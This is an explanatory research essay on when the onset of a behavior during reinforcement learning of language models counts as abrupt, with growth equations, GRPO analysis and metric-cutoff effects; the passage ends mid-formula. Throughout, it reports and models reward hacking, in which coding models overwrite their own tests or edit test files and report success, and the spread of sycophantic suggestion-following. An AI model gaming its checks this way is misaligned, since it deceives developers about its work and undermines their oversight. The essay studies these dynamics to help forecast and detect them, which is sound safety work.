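# When the onset of a behavior in a reinforcement learning run counts as abrupt

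## What a sudden onset could mean

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by scoring its outputs and changing its weights so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. This can teach a model habits that nobody intended. *Steering RL Training* (2025), a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a small coding model that overwrote its own tests, or tried to, in 0.09% of its outputs before training. After about 80 to 100 training steps, it was doing so regularly. People often call a change like this sudden, but they could be making any of at least four claims, each of which can be true while the others are false.

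### How a run works and what it leaves behind

The model being trained, called the policy, assigns a probability to every possible output. A run repeats a cycle called the training step. In each step, the training program draws a batch of prompts, samples several outputs (rollouts) from the policy for each prompt, gives each rollout a score called the reward, and updates the weights once. In the coding run above, each step used 256 rollouts, 16 for each prompt. The run's 200 steps took about three hours, or roughly 54 seconds each.

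That run used GRPO, a common training method that grades on a curve: it compares each rollout only with the other rollouts for the same prompt. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, studied the same test-overwriting trick across 305 runs, and they approximate the comparison as

a = (q − μ) / σ

where q is the rollout's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that prompt. In their environment a program earns 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing either the real tests or the tests that the model wrote for itself. Suppose that 15 of 16 rollouts compile and fail, and one passes by replacing the tests. The mean is 0.69 and the standard deviation 0.73, so the cheating rollout gets a = +3.9 and each of the others gets −0.26. The update then makes the cheating rollout, and outputs like it, more likely. If all 16 rollouts earn the same reward, every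 a is zero and the prompt adds nothing to the reward signal. Earning a high reward through a flaw in the scoring, without doing the intended task, goes by the name of reward hacking.

A run produces two kinds of record, and the first is the training log. Training generates rollouts at every step anyway, so saving them adds little work. Deng and colleagues kept the text, the reward and a behavior label (hack, correct or other) for every rollout. But each step has a fixed number of rollouts on a few new prompts, so part of any fluctuation in the log comes from the prompts. If 0.09% of rollouts are hacks, a run with 256 rollouts per step produces about one hack every four steps.

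The other record comes from checkpoints, saved copies of the model at particular steps. Researchers can test a checkpoint afterwards on any prompts, with as many samples as their compute allows. Deng and colleagues drew 1,024 samples for each of 992 problems before training began, about a million in all. Tests on that scale take too much compute to repeat at every step, so checkpoint records tend to be less noisy than logs but cover fewer steps. Logs and checkpoint tests can also measure slightly different things. In *Steering RL Training*, the test function always had the same name during training. The separate evaluation, which found hacking in about 79% of outputs at the end, varied the name to make sure the model had not just memorized it.

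Both records give estimates of the behavior rate, the share of sampled outputs that show the behavior in question. The onset is the first step at which the behavior meets a stated rule for being present. Deng and colleagues write H(t) for the share of rollouts that hack at step t and define the onset as

t_τ = min { t : H(t) ≥ τ }, with τ = 0.5

so that hacking begins, officially, when half the rollouts do it. *Steering RL Training* counts a run as having reward hacked once hacking rollouts outnumber correct ones in a step. A step with 30% hacks, 20% correct programs and 50% ordinary failures would pass that rule and fail the other.

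An onset marks when a behavior appears, but measuring how long the change takes requires the transition width, the number of steps the rate takes to go from 10% to 90% of its final level. If the rate settles at 80%, the width is the number of steps between reaching 8% and reaching 72%. Two runs can both cross the 50% mark at step 90 even if one has a transition width of 8 steps and the other has a width of 120.

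### Brief, too fast to catch, or unforeseen

In the mildest sense, an onset is sudden if its transition width is small compared with the length of the run. This is easy to check but fairly weak, because the researcher chooses the length of the run. A 20-step climb takes up a tenth of a 200-step run but only a hundredth of a 2,000-step run, so it looks nearly vertical on the second plot even if the model did exactly the same thing in both.

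A safety team has more reason to ask whether the change finished before anyone could look or act, which depends on the gap between checks and the time people need to respond. If a lab tests a checkpoint every 50 steps, a 20-step climb can fall entirely between two tests, however long the run is. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives at least one published figure for human response times. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring surfaces something concerning. For the most serious alerts, it expects its teams to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. At 54 seconds a step, that hour covers about 67 steps, and the 20-step climb takes 18 minutes. This conversion is only illustrative, because OpenAI's procedure deals with events like unauthorized access more than with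 a drifting rate, and steps in a very large run probably take much longer, which would give people more time to respond.

A sudden onset could mean one that takes up a small part of the run or one that happens between two evaluations, and an onset can meet one definition without meeting the other. A 50-step climb in a 10,000-step run is brief, but a lab that evaluates every 10 steps will measure it several times on the way up. In a 200-step run, the same climb takes a quarter of the training, which isn't brief, but a lab that evaluates only at steps 100 and 200 could miss it.

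A sudden onset can also be one that came as a surprise, meaning that earlier data did not predict it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, explains why this matters for safety. If a little more training can produce a new ability, tests on intermediate checkpoints offer only limited assurance about the final model. But whether a change is a surprise depends on who was forecasting and what they looked at, and a fast change is not always a surprise.

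Deng and colleagues describe the test-overwriting runs as training that finds an initially rare exploit and rapidly amplifies it, yet they forecast the onset before the run started. They fitted a simulator to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters. To forecast the onset for a 4-billion-parameter model, they gave the simulator only the training recipe (prompt order, learning rate, rollouts per prompt) and samples from the model before reinforcement learning. Across eight recipes, the simulator's median onset differed from the real median by 11.3% on average, or about 11 steps for an onset at step 100. Using five real runs of the same recipe to predict the median of five others gave an error of 23.5%.

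The averages make both methods look slightly more accurate than they are, because both have an error of exactly zero on the recipe with the lowest learning rate. This is probably because no run reached the 50% mark there and the study assigns such runs the final step. Without that recipe, the average error is 12.9% for the simulator and 26.9% for the real runs, so the simulator still has the lower error.

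Deng and colleagues found that a model that hacks more before training can take substantially longer to reach the 50% mark than one that hacks less. So a team that watched only the base rate (the behavior rate before reinforcement learning begins) could have been surprised by an onset that a better forecast would have predicted. Even the better forecast gives only a distribution of onsets, because repeats of one recipe with different random seeds reach the mark at different steps. It also needed earlier runs in the same environment with the exploit already labeled, which a team meeting the exploit for the first time would not have.

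Sometimes a behavior has measurable warning signs, but nobody knows to look for them. One example is grokking, a phenomenon mostly seen in small networks that learn tasks such as clock arithmetic by ordinary training on examples, without rewards. The network fits its training examples early, but its accuracy on unseen examples shoots up only after a long plateau. Measurements of the network's internals show that the responsible mechanism grows gradually throughout the plateau. This growth is a precursor, meaning a measurable change that comes before the behavior itself becomes frequent. However, researchers worked out what to measure by analyzing the finished network, and then went back to the earlier checkpoints. Barez and colleagues report that nearly all evidence for this sort of early warning is retrospective. A team's surprise is therefore evidence that nobody predicted the behavior,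 but not that nobody could have predicted it.

### Why the rate almost never literally jumps

"Sudden" could also literally mean discontinuous, with the behavior's rate jumping from one value to another without passing through the values in between. This almost never happens in a model that samples its outputs at random.

Write θ for the weights and B for the set of outputs that show the behavior. For a given prompt x the behavior rate is

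p(θ) = Σ π_θ(y | x), summed over all outputs y in B

and the overall rate is the average of this over prompts. The model writes an output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so π_θ(y | x) is a product of token probabilities. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that in a standard transformer with smooth components, the internal state behind each next-token prediction is a real-analytic function of the weights. That is a strong form of smoothness, and it implies continuity. A function called softmax then turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. It is real-analytic as well, as *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) notes, because the sum is always positive. Both coding studies capped outputs at 1,536 tokens, so B is finite, if enormous. Finite sums and products of continuous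 functions are continuous, and so p is continuous in θ.

Now take the weights before and after a single update and slide from one to the other:

θ(s) = (1 − s) θ_t + s θ_{t+1}, with s going from 0 to 1

If the rate is 20% at one end of the gap and 35% at the other, some mixture of the two policies gives exactly 27%, and other mixtures give every other rate in between. Training never produces these mixtures, but anyone who saved both sets of weights could build and sample from them.

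The argument doesn't limit how fast the rate can change, and one large enough update could carry it from 1% to 90%. A continuous curve therefore doesn't rule out that the change was brief or too fast for the checks to catch. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, gives a template for sharp transitions in which every finite system has a smooth curve, only the idealized limit is a step, and the quantity to estimate is the width of the transition. Barez and colleagues likewise use the physicists' term "phase transition" for a qualitative shift without assuming a discontinuity.

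The argument fails when the model always takes its most likely token, which is called greedy decoding and which some evaluations use because it gives repeatable answers. Suppose cheating depends on a choice between two tokens, and one update moves the cheating token from 49.9% to 50.1%. The cheating rate then rises by 0.2 percentage points under random sampling, but from 0% to 100% under greedy decoding. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues drew this contrast in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (1999). When a system always picks the action with the highest estimated value, an arbitrarily small change in an estimate can flip the choice, whereas small changes to the weights of a sampled policy cause only small changes in its behavior.

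On a test with many prompts, the greedy output usually flips at different steps for different prompts. A greedy curve over 200 prompts would therefore climb in increments of half a percentage point, unless the prompts are so alike that their outputs flip together. Even so, a training log built from random samples and a greedy test of the checkpoints can show quite different shapes for the same run.

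Sampling with a top-p cutoff is a smaller exception. Deng and colleagues set theirs to 0.95, so at each token the program kept the most likely candidates until they covered 95% of the probability and discarded the rest. When a token enters the kept set, its probability jumps from zero, but by at most about 5 percentage points. Rounding the weights to low precision also takes a model outside the theorem, as Nikolaou and colleagues acknowledge, and so does any discrete choice inside the network, such as sending each token to a few of many sub-networks. These exceptions would probably cause small jumps in a behavior's rate rather than a large one, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

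### Model size and training time

The dispute over sudden change in language models was first about increases in model size. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They also spoke of a phase transition, meaning a dramatic change that nobody would have foreseen from smaller systems. That definition is more about whether the change was predictable than whether it was continuous. Critics replied that the choice of scoring rule had produced many of the jumps.

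When a behavior is plotted against model size, each point on the curve is a separately trained model, and adding a point between two others requires another full training run. In reinforcement learning, the behavior can be plotted against training time, where the points are checkpoints from a single run. A lab can save as many checkpoints as it has room for and sample each one as often as its compute allows, so it can usually measure whether the behavior's rate rose over two steps or forty.

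## Why reward training gives a long flat stretch and then a fast rise

A rewarded behavior that starts rare will often stay rare for most of a run and then spread quickly, even if nothing about the training changes. Training can only reinforce outputs that the model produces, so a rare behavior gets little reinforcement at first and more as it becomes common. This feedback loop can produce a gradual rise or a nearly vertical one, depending on how the size of each update varies with the behavior's current rate. A model with only two possible outputs is enough to work this out.

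### Growth with two possible outputs

Take a single prompt to which the policy responds with a hack, with probability p, or with something else, with probability 1 − p. A hack earns D more reward than the alternative, and h is the learning rate, which sets the size of the updates. The easiest quantity to follow is the log-odds,

z = ln(p / (1 − p))

because a softmax policy gives each output a score, and z is the difference between the two scores. A rate of 0.09% corresponds to z = −7.0, a rate of 50% to z = 0, and a rate of 90% to z = 2.2.

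The simplest training method is the plain policy gradient, which changes the weights in whatever direction raises the average reward fastest. Li (2025), in *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, writes out what a single sample does to the scores. Suppose the sampled output has probability P and advantage A, meaning its reward relative to a baseline. Its own score then rises by h(1 − P)A, while every other output's score falls by hA times that output's probability. With two outputs, a sampled hack moves z by 2h(1 − p)A₁, and a sampled non-hack moves it by −2hpA₀, where A₁ and A₀ are the two advantages. Hacks turn up with probability p and non-hacks with probability 1 − p, so the average movement is 2hp(1 − p)(A₁ − A₀). The difference A₁ − A₀ is just D, and h can absorb the 2. With t counting training steps,

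dz/dt = hDp(1 − p)

A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, which gives

dp/dt = hDp²(1 − p)²

For a rare behavior, p enters this equation twice, because the model has to sample a hack before it can learn from one and because a given rise in log-odds adds very little to a rate close to zero. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) derives the same dependence for any number of outputs. The expected change in an output's score is proportional to the output's probability, so the score of a rare output barely changes at first, even if that output is the best one available. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* calls this kind of growth "rich-get-richer".

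GRPO changes the equation because it divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, works out the result for rewards of 0 or 1. A success gets an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and a failure gets −√(p/(1 − p)). If hacks are the successes and p is 0.09%, each hack gets an advantage of 33. The gap between the two advantages is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which takes the place of D:

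dz/dt = h√(p(1 − p))

dp/dt = h(p(1 − p))^1.5

Each hack now counts for more when hacks are rare, which partly offsets their rarity. This assumes that the program uses the exact value of p, which it could estimate closely from a very large group of rollouts for each prompt.

A natural-gradient update goes further. It measures the size of a step by how much the output probabilities change, instead of by how much the weights change. In the two-output case, this means dividing the plain gradient by p(1 − p), which leaves

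dz/dt = hD

dp/dt = hDp(1 − p)

The log-odds now rise at a constant rate, so p follows a logistic curve, the same S-shape that describes a fitter variant taking over a population.

### One base rate, three curves

The coding model in *Steering RL Training* had a base rate of 0.09% and was hacking regularly after 80 to 100 steps, so suppose that hacking reaches 50% at step 90. All three equations can fit both points with a suitable h for each, but they give different rates for the steps in between.

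| Growth law | Reaches 1% | Reaches 10% | Reaches 50% | Reaches 90% | Transition width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic: p(1 − p) | step 31 | step 62 | step 90 | step 118 | 56 steps |
| 1.5-power: (p(1 − p))^1.5 | step 63 | step 83 | step 90 | step 97 | 14 steps |
| Squared: p²(1 − p)² | step 81 | step 89 | step 90 | step 91 | 2 steps |

To check these numbers, integrate 1 divided by the growth law. The time between any two rates is proportional to the difference in the integral, I(p), which is

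- logistic: I(p) = ln(p/(1 − p))
- 1.5-power: I(p) = 2(2p − 1)/√(p(1 − p))
- squared: I(p) = 2 ln(p/(1 − p)) + (2p − 1)/(p(1 − p))

These three integrals rise by 7.01, 66.6 and 1,124 between 0.09% and 50%, and by 4.39, 10.7 and 26.6 between 10% and 90%. With 90 steps between 0.09% and 50%, the squared law therefore gives a 10%-to-90% width of 90 × 26.6/1,124, or about 2 steps.

The difference comes from the doubling times. Under the logistic law, the rate of a rare behavior doubles about every 9 steps. Under the squared law, the first doubling takes 45 steps, the second 22, and the third 11. Halfway to the onset, the rate has only risen from 0.09% to 0.18%, which most people would call flat on an ordinary plot.

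Each law fixes the length of the climb relative to the wait before it, not the number of steps the climb takes. For a 0.09% base rate, the climb from 10% to 90% takes 63% as long as the time to onset under the logistic law and 2.4% as long under the squared law. With the same hD, however, the squared curve would reach 50% after about 14,400 steps, compared with 90 for the logistic curve, and its climb would take 341 steps, six times as long as the logistic one. To reach 50% at step 90, the squared law needs a value of hD about 160 times as large as the logistic law does.

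This ratio also depends on the base rate, much more strongly under the squared law. If the behavior starts at 1% and still reaches 50% at step 90, the squared law gives a width of 22 steps and the logistic law gives 86. If it starts at 0.001%, the logistic width is still 34 steps, but under the squared law the whole rise happens within a single update. So a behavior that starts out rarer should look more abrupt, even with the same training method.

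It's safer to read the two-step figure as "a handful of updates at most." Near p = 50%, the fitted squared law implies that one update would move the rate from about 17% to about 83%, and a smooth equation is a poor guide to jumps that large. The logistic and squared curves are still useful references for measured onsets. A climb that takes more than half as long as the wait before it looks logistic, while one that takes a few percent of the wait looks squared.

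### Groups with nothing to learn from

Real groups are small, so at low rates GRPO doesn't follow the 1.5-power curve between the two references, where it would seem to belong. The coding run used groups of 16, and at a base rate of p = 0.09%, the chance that a group contains no hack is (1 − p)^16, or 98.6%.

Groups in which every rollout fails give the policy no learning signal. *Stepwise Guided Policy Optimization* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes such groups as common in the early and middle stages of training. This can also happen with behaviors that aren't extremely rare. In an example from *Where Groups Split* (2026), with a 5% success rate and groups of 8, all the rollouts get the same reward 66% of the time. In the coding environment, a group without hacks can still produce an update, because some programs compile and others don't, but that update isn't based on a direct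 comparison between hacking and anything else.

The small group also limits how much a rare hack can count. A lone hack in a group of 16 gets an advantage of √15, or about 3.9, instead of 33, and it gets the same 3.9 whether its underlying probability is 0.09% or 0.0009%. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the exact size of the update when k of G rollouts succeed:

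√(k(G − k)) / G

For one success in 16, this is 0.242. When p is small, the chance of exactly one success is about 16p, so the average push is about 3.9p. It is proportional to p, as in the plain policy gradient, rather than to √p, so early GRPO growth follows the squared law. At a rate of 0.09%, the average push is only 12% of what the large-group formula gives. The same paper estimates that a prompt with a 5% success rate needs about 70 rollouts for the large-group formula to be accurate. By the same reasoning, a behavior that occurs 0.09% of the time would need several thousand.

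As hacking spreads, more groups contain a mixture of outcomes, and the large-group formula becomes more accurate. With groups of 16, the average push is 85% of the large-group value when p is 10%, and 97% when p is 50%. Adding up the exact pushes along the whole path gives a combined curve that reaches 1% at step 80, 10% at step 88, 50% at step 90 and 90% at about step 92. Its transition width is about 3.5 steps, closer to the squared curve's 2 steps than to the large-group formula's 14.

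All of this describes averages, but at low rates the actual growth depends on a small number of lucky samples. To reach 50% at step 90 under the squared law, each sampled hack has to raise the odds of hacking by about 5%. It then takes about 14 hacks to double the rate, and at first these arrive at random intervals averaging 4.3 steps. If δ is the rise in log-odds from each hack, then summing the randomness of all the waits gives a standard deviation for the onset of roughly

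T√(δ/2)

where T is the average onset. Here that is 90 × √(0.049/2), or about 14 steps. Repeats of the same run with different seeds could easily reach 50% anywhere from step 76 to step 104, even though the climb in each one takes only a few steps.

For a rarer behavior, the wait for the first example can take up a large part of the run. If one rollout in 100,000 shows the behavior, a run with 256 rollouts per step needs 391 steps on average to produce one. About one run in ten will have an example by step 41, and another one in ten will still have none by step 900. A 200-step run has a 40% chance of ever producing the behavior. A single example does little if it raises the odds by only 5%. But if the updates are strong enough for each example to nearly triple the odds, the wait for the first example makes up more than 60% of the average time to onset. In that case, the model has not yet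 produced the behavior during part of the flat stretch, and even a perfectly precise measurement of its rate would show no change rather than slow growth.

### What the two-output model leaves out

A real model has far more than two outputs, and D changes as the others do. In the test-overwriting environment, a correct program earns as much as a successful hack, so hacking has a large advantage while most programs fail and a smaller one if the model learns to solve the problems honestly. Yao and colleagues describe a related delay. Early in training, the policy moves toward outputs that it already samples often and that earn a fairly good reward. A better output that it rarely samples stays about as rare or becomes rarer, and its probability starts to rise only once the common outputs are close to saturation. A plot of the better output's probability would show a plateau even while the policy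 was changing a great deal.

The equations also describe one prompt, but a base rate is an average over many. Suppose the 0.09% comes from a 1% hacking rate on 9% of the prompts and no hacking on the rest. Under the squared law, growth depends on the average of p², which is about 11 times as high as it would be if every prompt had a rate of 0.09%, so hacking would start growing about 11 times as fast. This may partly explain why the base rate alone is a poor guide to when hacking takes over, as Deng and colleagues found.

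The prompts aren't independent either, because the same weights produce the responses to all of them. Learning to hack on one problem can make hacking more likely on many others, including ones where it has never appeared. An update aimed at something else, such as getting programs to compile, can also raise or lower the hacking rate. In the two-output model, the hacking rate grows only through sampled hacks, so the model could overestimate how long the flat stretch lasts.

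The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, can also affect the growth law. Adam, a common choice, divides each weight's update by the recent typical size of that weight's gradients. For a weight that receives a gradient only when a hack appears, the average gradient is proportional to p, but the typical size (a root mean square) is proportional to √p. Dividing one by the other leaves √p, which again gives the 1.5-power law. Most weights receive gradients from many sources, so the true effect is probably weaker. The optimizer could still widen the climb by several steps, so the transition width alone isn't enough to identify the growth law.

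### Easy problems that unlock harder ones

Shared weights can also produce a kind of plateau that would occur even if the model never had to wait for a lucky sample. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that must apply L operations in the right order and gets a reward only if the final result is right. The model is a small transformer that can already carry out each operation, so training only has to teach its attention layer which operation comes next. The theory follows the average gradient, which excludes sampling luck.

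Let Δ be, roughly, the chance of getting one step right. (More exactly, it is that chance minus the chance of any one irrelevant answer.) Once the model has begun to learn, its success rate on problems of length L is close to Δ^L, and the push toward better attention is proportional to

Δ^L (1 − Δ)

Long problems are hard to learn for the same reason as rare hacks, because the push from them is scaled by their success rate. When Δ is 0.5, the model solves a 5-step problem about 3% of the time, which is enough to learn from. It solves a 45-step problem about three times in 100 trillion attempts, apart from lucky guesses, which carry almost no information about the right method.

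Progress on short problems can lead to progress on long ones, because both use the same attention weights. For simplicity, suppose Δ is the same for both lengths. As Δ rises from 0.9 to 0.95 to 0.99, success on 5-step problems rises from 59% to 77% to 95%, and success on 45-step problems rises from 1% to 10% to 64%. A plot of only the long problems would seem to show a sudden new ability, even though the underlying skill had been improving since the start of the run.

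How long the model takes to move from one difficulty level to the next depends on the gap between them. Huang and colleagues consider training sets in which each problem length is R times the one before. They call a length visible once the model solves 1% of its problems, and mastered once it solves 99%. If R is very large, the model masters one length and then goes through a long plateau before the next becomes visible. The model makes progress on the longer problems only when Δ is very close to 1, and by then the factor (1 − Δ) makes the training signal from the shorter problems tiny. If R is moderate, the longer problems start to contribute while the shorter ones still provide a strong signal, so the model moves from each length to the next without a long plateau.

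Ignoring logarithmic factors, the plateau in the large-gap case lasts about

(L_max / η) × d^(C − 1)

steps, where L_max is the longest problem length, η is the learning rate, d is the number of possible states, and C is a constant that marks roughly how long a problem the model can learn without help from easier ones. For moderate R, the exponent of d falls to at most (1 − C/(C + R))C − 1. With C = 10 and R = 2, for example, it goes from 9 to 0.67, an enormous difference when d is large.

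In both cases, the theorems put the same upper limit on the duration of the climb from 1% to 99%, which is (L_max / η) times the length of the problem being learned. So the theory doesn't show that a gap in difficulty makes the climb faster. The gap lengthens the plateau before it, and a climb of the same duration looks more abrupt after a longer wait. The theorems also describe how times scale as d becomes very large, so they can't be used to predict the number of steps for a particular language model.

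Huang and colleagues tested the idea by training language models to multiply two N-digit numbers, with a reward only for an exactly correct product. They ran GRPO for 1,000 steps with 8 rollouts per prompt. A model with 1.5 billion parameters passed 90% accuracy within 100 steps when trained on 3-digit or 4-digit problems alone. The same model stayed at zero accuracy for the whole run when trained on 5-digit problems alone. A 4-billion-parameter model succeeded when trained on 4, 5 or 6 digits, so the difficulty at which learning fails to start depends on the model.

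They then mixed problems of different lengths. The smaller model trained either on every length from 3 to 9 digits or only on 3, 6 and 9. The larger one trained on 4, 6 and 10 digits or on 4, 10 and 18. With small gaps between lengths, accuracy rose in steps, and each length began to improve quickly soon after the next shorter one had made substantial progress. With large gaps, the middle length went through a long plateau and the hardest stayed at zero throughout. Too little practice on the harder problems probably doesn't explain this, because each length made up a third of the smaller model's prompts in the mixture with large gaps, compared with a seventh in the one with small gaps.

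The evidence is better for the plateaus than for the jumps. Huang and colleagues tested accuracy only every 25 steps, so a climb lasting 3 steps and one lasting 20 could look the same. They also used greedy decoding, which could have made the rises look sharper. In a separate test with a small network, they trained on sequences of 5 and 35 operations, and performance on the longer ones stayed near zero until training ended. That fits the predicted plateau but doesn't show how fast the rise would have been. They also varied only the length of the problems. Hard problems in ordinary training may need facts or methods that can't be learned from easier problems, and it isn't clear that a smooth range of difficulty would help with those.

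### Traits that spread alongside rewarded ones

Up to this point, the behavior in question has been one that earns reward. A behavior can also spread because it tends to appear in the same outputs as something else that does. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track the average value of a trait from one generation to the next. For a behavior that is either present or absent in an output, one training step changes its rate by

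Δp = p(1 − p)(w₁ − w₀)

In this equation, Δ means "change in," w₁ is the average factor by which the update multiplies the probability of outputs with the behavior, and w₀ is the same average for outputs without it. If 0.09% of outputs contain hacking and an update makes such outputs 5% more likely, the rate rises by 0.0045 percentage points.

The equation holds for any optimizer and any number of outputs, and it has no reward term. The three growth laws differ only in how w₁ − w₀ depends on p. For example, w₁ − w₀ is constant under the logistic law and proportional to p(1 − p) under the squared law. The equation is too general to forecast an onset by itself, because it gives the change in the overall rate only when the effect of an update on individual outputs is already known or measured.

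Soubki and colleagues tested the equation by training a 0.5-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a suggested answer from another person, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the model ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. The equation's predicted changes closely matched the measured ones over 100 updates. A training log with only reward would have shown the model improving at arithmetic, but not its tendency to follow wrong suggestions.

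*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, examines more broadly which training pressures make a trait more common. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that gives these pressures numerical values so that researchers can compare them. The variety of the training may be one such pressure. In the toy model from the forum post *Physics of RL*, enough variety can let reward-seeking (reasoning about how to get a high reward) prevail even if it starts out very rare.

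Under the squared law, a rare behavior's time to onset is inversely proportional to its base rate times the share of rollouts that can reinforce it. Suppose training covers 100 environments equally, and each has its own trick that works nowhere else. Only 1% of the rollouts can reinforce any one trick, while all of them can reinforce a strategy that works everywhere. The general strategy could therefore start out almost 100 times as rare as each trick and still take over first. Someone who tracked only the tricks, one environment at a time, could see 100 flat lines until the general strategy appeared in all of the environments.

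## The threshold for counting a behavior as present

Researchers have to choose two cutoffs to date the onset of a behavior. One sets what counts as showing the behavior in a single output, and the other sets what share of outputs must show it before the behavior counts as present. Either choice can change how abrupt the same run looks.

### All-or-nothing scores

The argument that scoring rules can produce apparent jumps comes from Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). They made it about model size, but it works the same way for training time. The arithmetic is the same as for the multi-step problems that Huang and colleagues studied. If an answer counts only when all L independent sub-steps are right, and the model gets each one right with probability q, the success rate is

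p = q^L

Now let q rise steadily from 50% to 95% on a task with five sub-steps.

| Success on each sub-step | 50% | 65% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success on all five | 3.1% | 11.6% | 32.8% | 77.4% |

The sub-step rate rises by 15 points from each column to the next, while the full success rate rises by 8.5 points, then 21, then 45. Steady improvement on the sub-steps therefore looks like a slow start and a steep finish when measured by full success.

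Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on the GPT-3 family by scoring the same outputs in two ways. When an answer to an arithmetic problem had to be entirely right, performance on four-digit and five-digit answers jumped as the models got larger. When they instead counted roughly how many digits were wrong, scores for the same answers improved smoothly. They also looked at claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. More than 92% of the claims relied on either exact string match, which is all-or-nothing, or multiple-choice grade, which gives full credit if the right option has the highest probability, even by a small margin.

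A cutoff like the one in multiple-choice grade creates a jump however slowly the model improves. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proves more generally that whenever a rising score crosses a cutoff, the pass-or-fail version of that score jumps at the crossing. The jump is evidence of when the score crossed the cutoff, but not of how fast it was rising.

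Requiring several correct sub-steps for a score delays its rise more reliably than it shortens it. Suppose the error rate on each sub-step starts at 50% and halves every 10 training steps. With five sub-steps, the rate of completing all of them reaches 50% around step 20 and takes 41 steps to rise from 10% to 90%. With fifty sub-steps, it reaches 50% around step 52, but the rise from 10% to 90% still takes 44 steps. The rise does shorten if the success rate on each sub-step instead increases in a straight line from 50% to 100% over 100 steps. It then takes 70 steps with five sub-steps and 9 steps with fifty. However, skills probably don't often improve that evenly as they approach 100%.

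*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether smoother scores would make the jumps disappear. Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and evaluated a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. On four difficult benchmarks, including the exam questions of MMLU, all three models did no better than guessing until their pretraining loss (the average error in predicting the next token) fell to about 2.2. For MMLU and a Chinese equivalent, they then replaced accuracy with the probability the model gave to the correct option, which involves no cutoff, and the tipping point remained. They also tried the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors of the predicted probabilities. It improved before the tipping point but got no better than 0.75, the score a model gets by giving each of the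 four options 25%.

Du and colleagues' result is good evidence that a flat stretch can be real. It is weaker evidence for fast rises, because performance climbed gradually once the loss fell below 2.2.

*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) raises a different objection, which is that smoother scores measure something other than the behavior of interest. Someone who needs working code cares how often the whole program works, and a smooth measure of partial progress doesn't explain why that rate suddenly went up. The paper also proves that the number of steps in a task can't explain every steep curve. If success on each step follows the usual scaling law, the combined success rate falls behind that law as models grow, because the hardest step limits it. On five of eight tasks with deliberately unusual patterns, growth instead sped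 up relative to the law.

Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, because researchers have also found sharp transitions in continuous scores and in the internals of single runs. For example, *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) replaced exact match with the largest error on any one token and still found that results across seeds fell into two separate clusters.

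### Where the criticism applies to a behavior rate

This criticism mostly doesn't apply to a behavior rate. Each output gets a score of 0 or 1, but the average of many scores estimates the probability of the behavior, which is what researchers want to know. If hacking goes from 1% to 60% of outputs in ten steps, the model's probability of hacking has also gone from 1% to 60%, and the scoring hasn't made a gradual change in that probability look abrupt.

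The criticism does apply to composite behaviors. Suppose an agent can cheat only by finding the test file, editing it and then reporting success. The rate of the whole sequence is the product of three rates, each conditional on the steps before it, and it can stay close to zero while all three are rising. The jump in completed cheating would still be real and harmful, but a team that tracked the three steps separately could have anticipated it.

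Schaeffer and colleagues rescored finished models, so they could change the metric without changing the outputs. In reinforcement learning, though, the scoring rule is part of the training. If only completed hacks earn reward, an agent that never completes one may not improve at the separate parts either, much like the small model that stayed at zero on 5-digit multiplication. In that case the all-or-nothing reward causes the plateau, so plotting a different metric wouldn't remove it.

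The criticism also applies to behaviors that come in degrees. Suppose the average reply lengthens by 2 words per training step, from 300 words to 700, and a reply counts as "too long" above 500 words. If reply lengths vary around the average with a standard deviation of 50 words, the share of overlong replies goes from 10% to 90% in 64 steps. With a standard deviation of 20 words, it takes 26 steps. The average rises at the same speed in both cases, and the second climb is shorter only because reply lengths vary less. The same thing can happen when an AI judge gives graded scores and the researchers count everything above some score as harmful.

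A cutoff for each prompt has a similar effect. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses behavior frequency, the share of prompts on which the behavior's probability exceeds a chosen level. This is useful for finding prompts that reliably produce the behavior but, as with greedy decoding, a slight rise in probability can move a prompt across the cutoff.

### Different cutoffs, different dates

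The cutoff on the rate itself is easier to study, because researchers can apply several cutoffs to the same curve. Its effect differs between the two reference curves that start at 0.09% and reach 50% at step 90. On the logistic curve, a 2% cutoff puts the onset at step 40, and a 25% cutoff puts it at step 76. On the squared curve, the same cutoffs put it at steps 85.5 and 89.6.

A 36-step disagreement between two papers could therefore come entirely from their definitions. On a logistic curve, the distance between the dates for cutoffs a and b is

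[ln(b/(1 − b)) − ln(a/(1 − a))] / s

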